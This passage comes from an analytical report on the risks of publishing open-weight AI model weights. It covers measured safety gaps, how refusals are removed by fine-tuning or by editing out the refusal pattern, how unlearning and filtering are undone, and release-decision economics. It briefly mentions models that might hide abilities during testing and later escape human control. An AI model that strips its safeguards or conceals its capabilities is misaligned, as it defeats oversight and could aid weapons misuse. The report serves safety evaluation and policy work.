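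METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, including six it called urgent. It considers five of those implemented and the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches High, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it makes this decision through a "holistic process", and later said that it has internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, set before testing. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them in advance.

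This is the most important criticism because outsiders can't tell how far below the High threshold the retrained model fell. Moderate errors in the experiment wouldn't matter if gpt-oss missed the threshold by a wide margin, but if the gap was narrow, a slightly better training method could have changed the result.

For the review, OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether it should publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over METR's public account. METR says it removed one reference to an early draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

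METR was also not asked to consider actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that improved model without paying for the training.

### The safety gap at different sizes

OpenAI retrained one large model, so its experiment can't show how the difference between a safeguarded and an unsafeguarded model changes with size. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured this in two families of open-weight models, Llama 3 (1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5, 1.5, 7, 32 and 72 billion).

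They first estimated each model's effective dangerous capability:

E = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions a model gets right on WMDP, a test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the increase in E after someone removes the safeguards.

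The researchers removed safeguards either by fine-tuning on a few dozen examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, or by editing out the internal pattern linked to refusal. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while modified models complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on the biology questions, but accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest.

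If the modified models all complied with 95% of requests, E would be about 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest. For most of the original models, E stayed below 0.05 regardless of size. A developer that tested only safeguarded models would see little change in E as size increased and might conclude that larger models were no more dangerous, even though the gap between the original and modified models would widen with size.

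The formula probably makes this growth look smaller than it is. Guessing alone would give about 25% accuracy, which at 95% compliance gives an E of 0.24. If we rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as 100%, it rises from 40% for the smallest Llama model to 80% for the largest, and the gap roughly doubles.

The direction of this trend is convincing because it appeared in both families, but the trend is a poor basis for predicting the gap in a much larger model. Once compliance is near its maximum, the gap can grow only as fast as the multiple-choice score, which can't pass 100%. Two very capable models could therefore have almost the same gap even if one were much better at guiding someone through a real attack.

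The Llama models also differ in both size and training, because they come from versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. The original 70-billion-parameter model complied with dangerous requests far more often than the others. The researchers had to handle the largest model separately, in a compressed form, and could only fine-tune it.

Multiplying the two measures adds another uncertainty, because they come from different questions. A model might do well on harmless multiple-choice questions but answer the dangerous requests poorly. Fine-tuning also lowered scores on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the drop was smaller for larger models, and editing out refusals did not cause the same drop. An attacker may therefore lose very little performance by removing a large model's safeguards.

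A developer can avoid the flat line by building any forecast from small models with their safeguards removed. The forecast will still have all the errors of predicting a test score from smaller models, and it won't include abilities that someone adds later.

### What prompts alone miss

A tester with access to the weights can also discover knowledge that a model appears to have lost. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues (2025) studied models after developers had tried to erase hazardous knowledge from them, a process called unlearning. They attacked these models with five kinds of prompts and six kinds of tampering with the weights or internal activity. Fine-tuning reversed even the best unlearning methods within 16 training steps. A tester who could only send prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

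They also found that the success of tampering helped predict how well new kinds of prompts would work, and tended to give a cautious estimate. This is useful even for a hosted service, because testers can't think of every prompt that users will invent. But tampering only gives an estimate of the worst case for the methods tried, and a future method might do better.

Developers who leave dangerous material out of training still need such tests. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes research on models trained on DNA and protein sequences, including the open-weight model Evo 2. The researchers found that harmful knowledge could persist in the models' hidden layers despite filtering, and they recovered it through fine-tuning and by reading the models' internal activity. These models process genetic sequences, so the finding may not apply to chatbots,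 but it is a reason to check.

### How a fixed model improves after release

People can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights. They can write better prompts, give it a browser or a programming environment, let it check its work, or run it many times and keep the best answer. The software that organizes these steps is often called a scaffold, and anyone can improve it after the model is released.

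In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common measure for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. A method has a gain of ten if it raises a model's score as much as training it with ten times the compute would have. Most of the methods they reviewed had gains above five, and some above 20, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost. These figures predate today's dominant reasoning models, so they mainly indicate how large the effect can be.

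If log-odds rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, as in the earlier worked example, the gain is:

G = 10^(Δ / b)

Δ is how much the method raises the log-odds of success, and b is how much a tenfold increase in training compute would raise them.

More recently, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, and Z.ai credits the gain to post-training alone. With the worked example's invented slope of 0.64, this increase of about 1.31 in log-odds equals the effect of about 110 times the training compute. A slope of 0.44 would make it about 940 times, and a slope of 0.84 about 36 times. The measure's accuracy therefore depends on the scaling law behind it, and nobody has published one for ExploitBench that would settle which slope is right.

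OpenAI's deliberate cyber training of gpt-oss in 2025 barely changed the model's score, while Z.ai's broader training in 2026 more than doubled another model's score. The models and tests were different, and Z.ai may have spent far more than OpenAI assumed an attacker would. The comparison can't show what the newer methods would do to gpt-oss, but it makes the small gain in 2025 a weak guide to what training could achieve a year later.

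A developer could allow for such gains when it sets a limit. Suppose a model scores 30% on a test of a dangerous capability after worst-case fine-tuning, and the developer won't publish the weights of a model that could reach 50%. With the same slope of 0.64, a later method with a gain of five would raise the score to 40%, and one with a gain of 20 would raise it to just under 50%. If the two gains multiplied fully, to 100, the score would reach 61%. Methods often overlap, so multiplying their gains may overstate the total, but either method alone would take the model at least halfway to the limit.

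Researchers could check how outdated an estimate has become by repeating OpenAI's experiment on the same weights with current methods. The result would come too late to affect the release of gpt-oss, but developers would have a measurement of how much the highest capability attainable from fixed weights can rise in a year or more. They could use it when deciding about the next release.

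## Whether safeguards proven on small models hold on large ones

If worst-case fine-tuning makes a model too dangerous to publish, the developer can withhold the weights or try to build in a safeguard that survives further training. Researchers have tested such safeguards mostly on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. A developer that relies on such a safeguard for a large model is therefore extrapolating both the safeguard's effectiveness and the model's capabilities.

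### Deep Ignorance

The most thorough public test comes from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing a subject from a model's training text keeps the model from learning it.

The researchers took a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on biology related to biological threats, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. In the strictest version, they discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless, so only 5% of that stage's documents were removed. This two-step screening used less than 1% of the computing needed for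 training.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them on the biology questions from WMDP, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer separately, they did no better than guessing. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities, though they warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

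To imitate an attacker, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two specialized processors, and the researchers say that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Making the harmless WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and a hazardous collection might be harder to assemble.

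The safeguard failed when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a paper's abstract that contained the answer. Given both, the filtered models performed well, so a search tool could supply much of what filtering had removed. The researchers argue that a person with the same search tool could read the same page, which limits how much the model adds. That is less reassuring for a stronger model, which could explain and combine papers that a novice wouldn't understand.

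Circuit breaking, a kind of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, made the models worse at using such material when it was supplied in the prompt. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the material in the prompt.

### Does filtering get stronger with size?

*Deep Ignorance* tested only one size of model, so it doesn't show how the effect of filtering changes with model size. An experiment at Anthropic by Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, doesn't show this either. They removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

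Guessing would score 25% on that test, so the filter cut the model's margin above chance by a third. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, which left little knowledge to remove. Chen and colleagues describe the model's size only as "medium" and did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge. They also found that the classifier best at sorting sample documents didn't help when they added it to the real filter, and the harmful-knowledge score rose slightly. A developer therefore can't judge a filter only by how well it sorts examples.

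Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested two ways of filtering training data and found that both had a larger effect on larger models. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed either whole documents or only the medical words and phrases within them. At the largest size, the model trained without medical words and phrases predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30.

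This is the best evidence for extrapolating upward, but a growing ratio doesn't mean that the dangerous ability stays low. If C is the training compute and r is the slowdown from filtering, the filtered model is as good at the excluded subject as an unfiltered model trained with:

effective compute = C / r

If a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and r is still 7,000, the effective compute is about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, more than Rathi and Radford used for any of their models, filtered or not. r would have to grow in proportion to C to hold the excluded ability constant.

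OpenAI's filtering seemed to make little difference to the biology scores of the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues count the model as a case of ineffective filtering.

Outsiders can't easily find out why one filter works and another doesn't. Stella Biderman, who worked on Deep Ignorance, complains in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. Some developers may not yet filter for specific dangers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

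### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering also takes knowledge away from legitimate users. A developer that wants a full version for vetted biologists and a filtered version for everyone else would normally have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes training one model with removable parts.

One safeguard adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. Training on virology papers, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared parameters, so most of the specialized knowledge ends up in the module. The developer could delete the module before publishing the weights and keep it in a hosted version for approved users.

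Roland and colleagues tested this on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module weakened the model on that subject about as much as filtering, and larger models fell further behind an unfiltered model of the same size. But the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

Larger models also recovered less of the removed ability when the researchers fine-tuned them. But the researchers used about half a million tokens for every model, which was a much smaller share of the largest model's training than of the smaller models'. Someone attacking a valuable large model could use far more. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters. They also don't know whether ordinary post-training would mix the separated knowledge back together. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied the method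 to its production models.

Modules worked clearly better than filtering when the researchers hid the subject labels on half of the training text. The filtered models learned the excluded subjects about as well as an unfiltered model does 85% of the way through its training, while models with their modules deleted did about as well as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through. This could matter a lot for large models, because nobody can label trillions of tokens without mistakes.

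*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro does. The method adds new experts to a pretrained model, moves hazardous knowledge into them, and deletes them before release. If this worked at full size, a developer could test a model before deciding what to remove, whereas with filtering it has to guess what to remove before training begins.

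### Training models to resist tampering

Other researchers have tried to alter a model so that later training on harmful material has little effect. Several early methods seemed to work until other teams attacked them. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that one prominent method resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that attackers could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred training steps. They also tried teaching their own models false biology, but this gave no convincing improvement over filtering.

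Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got better results by acting during pretraining. They filtered out medical documents, then regularly interrupted training to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

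| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression became much harder to undo as the models grew, and at the largest size, undoing it took about 20 times as many tokens as undoing filtering alone. However, Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for the largest model, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's training text. With filtering alone, the largest model needed slightly less text to catch up than a model one-ninth its size.

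These numbers are far below the 300 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, mainly because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi mainly tested how well a model predicts medical papers, and a model may pick up the papers' style and vocabulary long before it learns many facts. Deep Ignorance used factual questions. A developer that cites a token count as proof of durability should therefore also report what the model could do after that much training, preferably on a task close to the feared misuse.

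### What a larger model could work out for itself

The case for trusting a filter on a larger model is that some knowledge can't be deduced. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, which develops the open-weight Inkling models, argues that much of biology depends on experimental findings, such as which conditions make a procedure work. A model learns these from specific documents, and better reasoning alone won't let it work out the result of an experiment it has never read about.

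But Thinking Machines calls this a hypothesis and accepts that a capable model might work out what its developer removed. Models can combine scattered hints from harmless documents, and no filter catches everything. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective again beyond some model size, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from a search tool. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each example.

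A developer could test for this by training filtered models of increasing size and measuring the excluded ability in each, with and without the relevant documents in the prompt. Forecasts for larger models would have the usual errors of scaling laws, and here too, an ability that measures near zero at every tested size could still appear in a larger model.

Filtering training data is less promising for cyberattacks than for biology because attackers use the same skills as ordinary programmers. Someone who writes an exploit has to read unfamiliar code, work out why a program crashes and fix a script that doesn't run. A developer can remove descriptions of known attacks, but removing the material that teaches debugging would ruin a coding assistant. Casper and colleagues treat separating offensive from defensive skills as an open problem.

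Two recent Chinese models illustrate how hard it is to keep cyber ability out of a model. By Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its cyber ability after the company removed related training data. GLM-5.3 became much better at hacking through broader post-training. Roland and colleagues confined cybersecurity papers to a removable module in a model with 800 million parameters, but they measured how well the model predicted the papers, not whether it could break into a computer.

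### ESM3 and Evo 2

Developers of biological models have already had to decide how far to trust filtering. In 2024, EvolutionaryScale introduced the protein model ESM3 in versions with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. It removed viral and toxin-related sequences from the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter version and published that version's weights. It kept the larger models on a hosted service, so it didn't have to assume that a filter tested on a small model would also work on one 70 times its size.

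In 2025, the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, and its partners published the weights of Evo 2, a DNA model, in versions with up to 40 billion parameters. Its training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The team initially found that the model performed poorly on these viruses, as intended.

The Princeton researchers later recovered some of the excluded ability, which showed that this weakness was partly superficial. They could probably do so in part because Evo 2 had still trained on a vast range of other genomes, including those of viruses that infect bacteria, and living things share many genetic patterns. More generally, Casper and colleagues say that the effects of filtering seem to last when it removes a whole field of science, but not when it removes a niche topic within a field the model otherwise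 knows well.

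## Comparing a release with what is already available

A developer that can't rely on safeguards surviving publication may still argue that its model's marginal risk is low because people can already use models and tools that are about as dangerous. If the marginal risk is low, publishing may be reasonable even if nobody can estimate the total harm. However, that conclusion depends heavily on what the developer compares its model with.

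### What marginal risk measures

Let R(A) be the expected yearly harm when people have a set A of models and other tools. The marginal risk of publishing a model m is:

marginal risk = R(A plus m) − R(A)

The baseline, A, can include search engines, textbooks, closed services and earlier open-weight models. R also depends on society's defenses, so marginal risk can be negative if a model helps defenders more than attackers.

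Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for assessing it:

- Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
- Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
- Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters and laws.
- Look for evidence that open models add risk despite those defenses.
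- Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with AI.
- State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven earlier studies of misuse against its steps for assessing how much risk open models add to what already exists, and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but they didn't show by themselves that open models made society less safe. For example, a model that accurately describes a dangerous pathogen may add little risk if the same description is on the internet.

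When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could tune an open image model to depict a particular person and existing defenses were weak.

The cyber judgment is now out of date. It was made in 2024, with no known evidence that attackers had used open models this way. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published browser fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. The judgment also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, which people still dispute. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack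 can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

The framework doesn't weigh marginal risk against the benefits of publishing, and it can't cover threats nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues therefore say it is "not a complete framework for making release decisions".

### Why a comparison can be easier

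The earlier formula for cyber losses multiplied the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of success and the damage. If a release changes only the chance of success, from 2% with the best existing model to 2.4% with the new one, expected losses rise by 20% whether there are 100 attackers or 100,000. The developer can calculate this percentage increase from the two success rates alone, and it will still be right if an unrealistic test inflates both rates by the same factor.

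The developer still doesn't know whether 20% amounts to $20 million or $2 billion. A cheaper or more convenient model may also attract more attackers, which would raise losses even if its success rate were no higher.

Chance can also hide real differences. If two models each solve about half of 100 separate tasks, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, or somewhat less if both attempt the same tasks. A developer that reports no significant difference should therefore say how large a difference its test could have detected. It should also put equal effort into both models. OpenAI didn't do this when it compared gpt-oss with other open models, because it retrained only gpt-oss.

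### The Inkling assessment

Thinking Machines based its decision to publish Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Inkling-Small (276 billion) in July 2026 mainly on marginal risk. Neither was among the most capable models in the world, so the company asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether the new models' ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of running and customizing them, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

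Its internal tests covered weapons and cyberattacks, other misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages. Four outside organizations then tested Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable people, including about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber abilities.
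- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model itself.

The company also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its weapons and cyber tests. It reported that these versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the model's scores on more than 20 general benchmarks, alongside those of five open models and three closed ones. It also reports how the model handles harmful requests. On one set of adversarial requests, Inkling scored 78.0%, and the other open models scored between 36.0% and 77.6%. But Thinking Machines says refusals aren't a durable safeguard for an open-weight model.

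For dangerous capabilities, the company published conclusions without scores. It did not name the open models it used for comparison on weapons and cyber tests, or say how large a difference would have counted as material, in either its account of the assessment or the model cards. It summarized the findings of all four outside organizations in one sentence of the account.

The general benchmarks make the conclusion about cyber capabilities plausible. GLM-5.2, which was already public, scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, while Inkling scored 63.8%. A model that is much worse at these tasks is unlikely to be much better at hacking. We can infer less about biology because none of the published benchmarks tests practical laboratory skill.

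The fine-tuning study also seems less demanding than OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. Thinking Machines describes training its models to comply, but not training them to be better at biology or hacking. Its results are therefore better evidence of what happens when someone removes the refusals than of what the most dangerous version built by a skilled group could do.

The comparison depends partly on who can run each model. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), a compressed version of Inkling-Small fits on one high-end processor, whereas the compressed Inkling needs at least four. Kimi K3 is open, but most people who have it cannot run it, according to a Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. For someone with a single processor, the right baseline is the best model that fits on it. By that standard Inkling-Small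 still looks unexceptional, since it tied with the similarly sized DeepSeek V4 Flash on a general index.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that open-weight models take four to seven months to match the cyber abilities of the best closed models. The lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

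AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities, breaking cryptography and working out what a compiled program does. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The gap was wider on the 32-step simulated network attack that AISI later used on Kimi K3. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than the headline range. But a full V4-Pro run cost an estimated $1.19 at DeepSeek's own price, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5.

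AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, where a new frontier model would be most likely to stand out. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. And the result doesn't show whether open models will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026.

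CAISI, the American institute, also judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the closed frontier in general ability by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly ahead of it. This method favors open models because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. The lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score. Epoch adds that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

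A newer Epoch estimate suggests that the cyber gap has not kept shrinking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The two organizations use different tests, so we can't tell whether the gap grew after July.

Results from Vals, an evaluation company, make the gap look smaller. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives in two simulated networks, compared with 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. The gap was wider in the harder network, where the DeepSeek model achieved 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's achieved 27.

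### A closed model is a different baseline

A developer might argue that its open model is safe to publish because a closed model with the same abilities is already on sale. A capability test would show no difference between them, but the closed model's operator can block requests and ban users. If its safeguards stop a share s of harmful attempts, and attackers then switch to an equal open model without safeguards, the number of attempts that get through rises by a factor of:

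1 / (1 − s)

Publishing the weights increases harmful use tenfold if a closed model's safeguards would stop 90% of attempts, but only by a quarter if they would stop 20%. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since their safeguards also fail, so a developer using a closed model as the baseline has to estimate the share of attempts its safeguards stop.

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equal tools without safeguards. A developer that treats those models as already available, and publishes a model that matches them, ends the lag early. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, adds in *Import AI 465* that most ideas for AI policy assume that governments can work through a small number of companies, and that powerful open models completely change this.

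### Small increases add up

Even a sensible baseline can move. Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, and each adds 5% to the risk that existed just before its release. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the total risk grows by:

1.05^10 − 1 = 0.63, or 63%

After 15 releases, the risk has more than doubled. A test with a margin of error of 14 points might not detect the increase from any single release.

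The baseline can also rise suddenly. A new open model that scored 50% on ExploitBench would have been a large advance over GLM-5.2 in early July 2026 but no advance in September, after Z.ai had published the stronger GLM-5.3. If publishing GLM-5.3 was a mistake, using it as the baseline makes later models that are just as dangerous look acceptable.

Developers or governments could instead measure every release against the models available on a fixed date. If they allowed a total increase of 20%, the fourth 5% step would exceed the limit, because the increases compound. But withholding that fourth model wouldn't remove the first three. So a fixed baseline is better for tracking the total danger, while a current one is better for estimating what withholding one more model would achieve.

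### When others will publish anyway

Developers often reply that withholding a model changes little if an equal one is already public. This is a good argument when the models really are equal, including in what they cost to run and how easily people can modify them. Withholding the second model would then deprive legitimate users of its benefits and barely inconvenience an attacker.

The argument fails for the first model to pass a dangerous threshold, because no equal open model exists yet. Its developer can only predict that someone else will publish one soon. Even if that prediction is correct, withholding the model buys time:

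harm avoided = extra harm per month × months until an equal open model appears

If the first such model would cause $20 million in extra damage a month, and an equally capable one would appear five months later, waiting until then would avoid $100 million in damage, or more if defenders use those months to fix weaknesses.

For a company at the closed frontier, the lag measured by AISI and Epoch is a rough guide to those months. A company that already has the best open model needs to know how far its nearest open rival trails it, which neither organization measured. The prediction can also be self-fulfilling, since developers that might all have withheld a model could each publish because they expect the others to.

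### Greenblatt's argument

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued that releasing open-weight models could do more good than harm even if they could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guessed that releasing such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had this ability, mostly from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19.

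He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large. But he thought there was about a 30% chance that far more powerful AI systems would later escape human control and take over. Open models could reduce that risk by helping outside researchers study AI safety and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He thought this benefit probably outweighed the deaths.

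Greenblatt concluded that people mainly worried about an AI takeover shouldn't campaign against releases of such models, but he did not conclude that companies should publish them. He called publishing them without an impartial and legitimate decision-maker unilateral and aggressive, and said that companies should keep their existing safety commitments, test for biological risks and filter out virology data. He expected open weights to become harmful on balance once models could greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or help design new biological weapons.

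Greenblatt's estimate of deaths is much higher than some others. Righetti's central estimates imply about 12,000 extra deaths a year from a comparable AI system, and his reviewers' estimates imply about 6,000. Critics argued that very few terrorists try to kill as many people as possible. Greenblatt replied that a few moderately competent attempts would be enough to support probabilities as low as his.

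Critics of the claim that open releases help safety research said that researchers mostly used small open models and rarely used DeepSeek's largest ones. If so, developers could publish small models, which are cheaper to filter, and keep most of the research benefit while withholding the most dangerous weights. Greenblatt expected researchers to use larger models over time, but accepted a substantial chance that further open releases would hardly matter for safety. Another critic feared that a model might hide its abilities during testing and then act without human control once its weights were public, which would increase the risk that Greenblatt hoped to reduce.

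The benefits of a release also depend on what is already available. The first open model past a threshold adds the most danger, but safety researchers may also learn the most from it. Later releases of equally capable models add less danger and less knowledge. Greenblatt's argument therefore depends on how much researchers would learn from a particular model that they couldn't learn from existing ones, or from private access to the new one. He acknowledged that the case for open weights would be much weaker if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models.

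## Deciding under uncertainty when release cannot be undone

Even with a good estimate of marginal risk, a developer still has to decide what to do with it. The simplest rule is to publish if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

B > p × H

B is the benefit of publishing, p is the probability that the model is dangerous, and H is the harm a dangerous model would cause. This rule compares publishing now with never publishing. It leaves out the option of waiting to learn more about the model before deciding, which is often better than either.

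### The value of keeping the choice open

Economists first studied this problem as a question about land. Someone who clears a forest cannot restore it after learning that it was valuable, but if they leave it standing, they can still clear it later. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a separate article by Claude Henry showed that the chance to learn before making an irreversible choice has a value of its own. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value.

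Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for it. For a release decision in which withholding is worth zero, the formula becomes:

option value = E[max(R, 0)] − max(E[R], 0)

R is the net value of publishing, and E is the average over all possibilities, weighted by probability. In the first term, the developer learns R before deciding, so it publishes only if R is positive. In the second, it has to decide now, based on the average. Option value can't be negative, because the developer could always ignore what it learned. It also doesn't depend on the developer disliking risk. The developer has to subtract the losses from delay separately.

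OECD's *Quasi-option value* lists three conditions for waiting to have quasi-option value: uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn. If no test could reduce the uncertainty, the developer would gain nothing by waiting.

### An invented release

Suppose publishing a model brings 100 units of benefit. There is a 4% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it also causes 2,000 units of harm. The expected value of publishing immediately is 100 − (0.04 × 2,000) = 20, so the simple rule favors release.

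Now suppose the developer can run a perfect test first, but the delay reduces the value of the outcome by 10 units. The developer publishes the model in the 96% of cases where it is safe and withholds it in the other 4%, where it loses only those 10 units. Waiting is therefore worth 96 − 10 = 86 units.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the test catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones. The developer then publishes a safe model in 86.4% of cases and a dangerous one in 1.2%. Each dangerous release does a net harm of 1,900 units (2,000 of harm minus 100 of benefit).

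| Choice | Value from safe releases | Net loss from dangerous releases | Cost of delay | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 96 | 76 | 0 | 20 |
| Perfect test first | 96 | 0 | 10 | 86 |
| Imperfect test first | 86.4 | 22.8 | 10 | 53.6 |

The option value with perfect information is 96 − 20 = 76 units, before subtracting losses from the delay. Even the imperfect test more than doubles the value of the decision, because its result changes what the developer should do. Publishing breaks even at a 5% chance of danger, and a model has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous if it passes the test and a 23% chance if it fails. About three-quarters of the models the developer withholds are therefore safe.

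A second test could correct some of these mistakes. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with cheap tests and moving to more realistic, expensive ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. A model that clearly fails an easy version of a task is unlikely to manage the real one, so testers may be able to stop there.

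This works only if the cheap first test rarely misses a dangerous model. In the invented example, a perfect second test that costs another 10 units would add about 8 units of expected value if the developer used it only on models that failed the first test. It would add about 14 if used only on models that passed, because the first test misses 30% of the dangerous ones.

### When waiting stops paying

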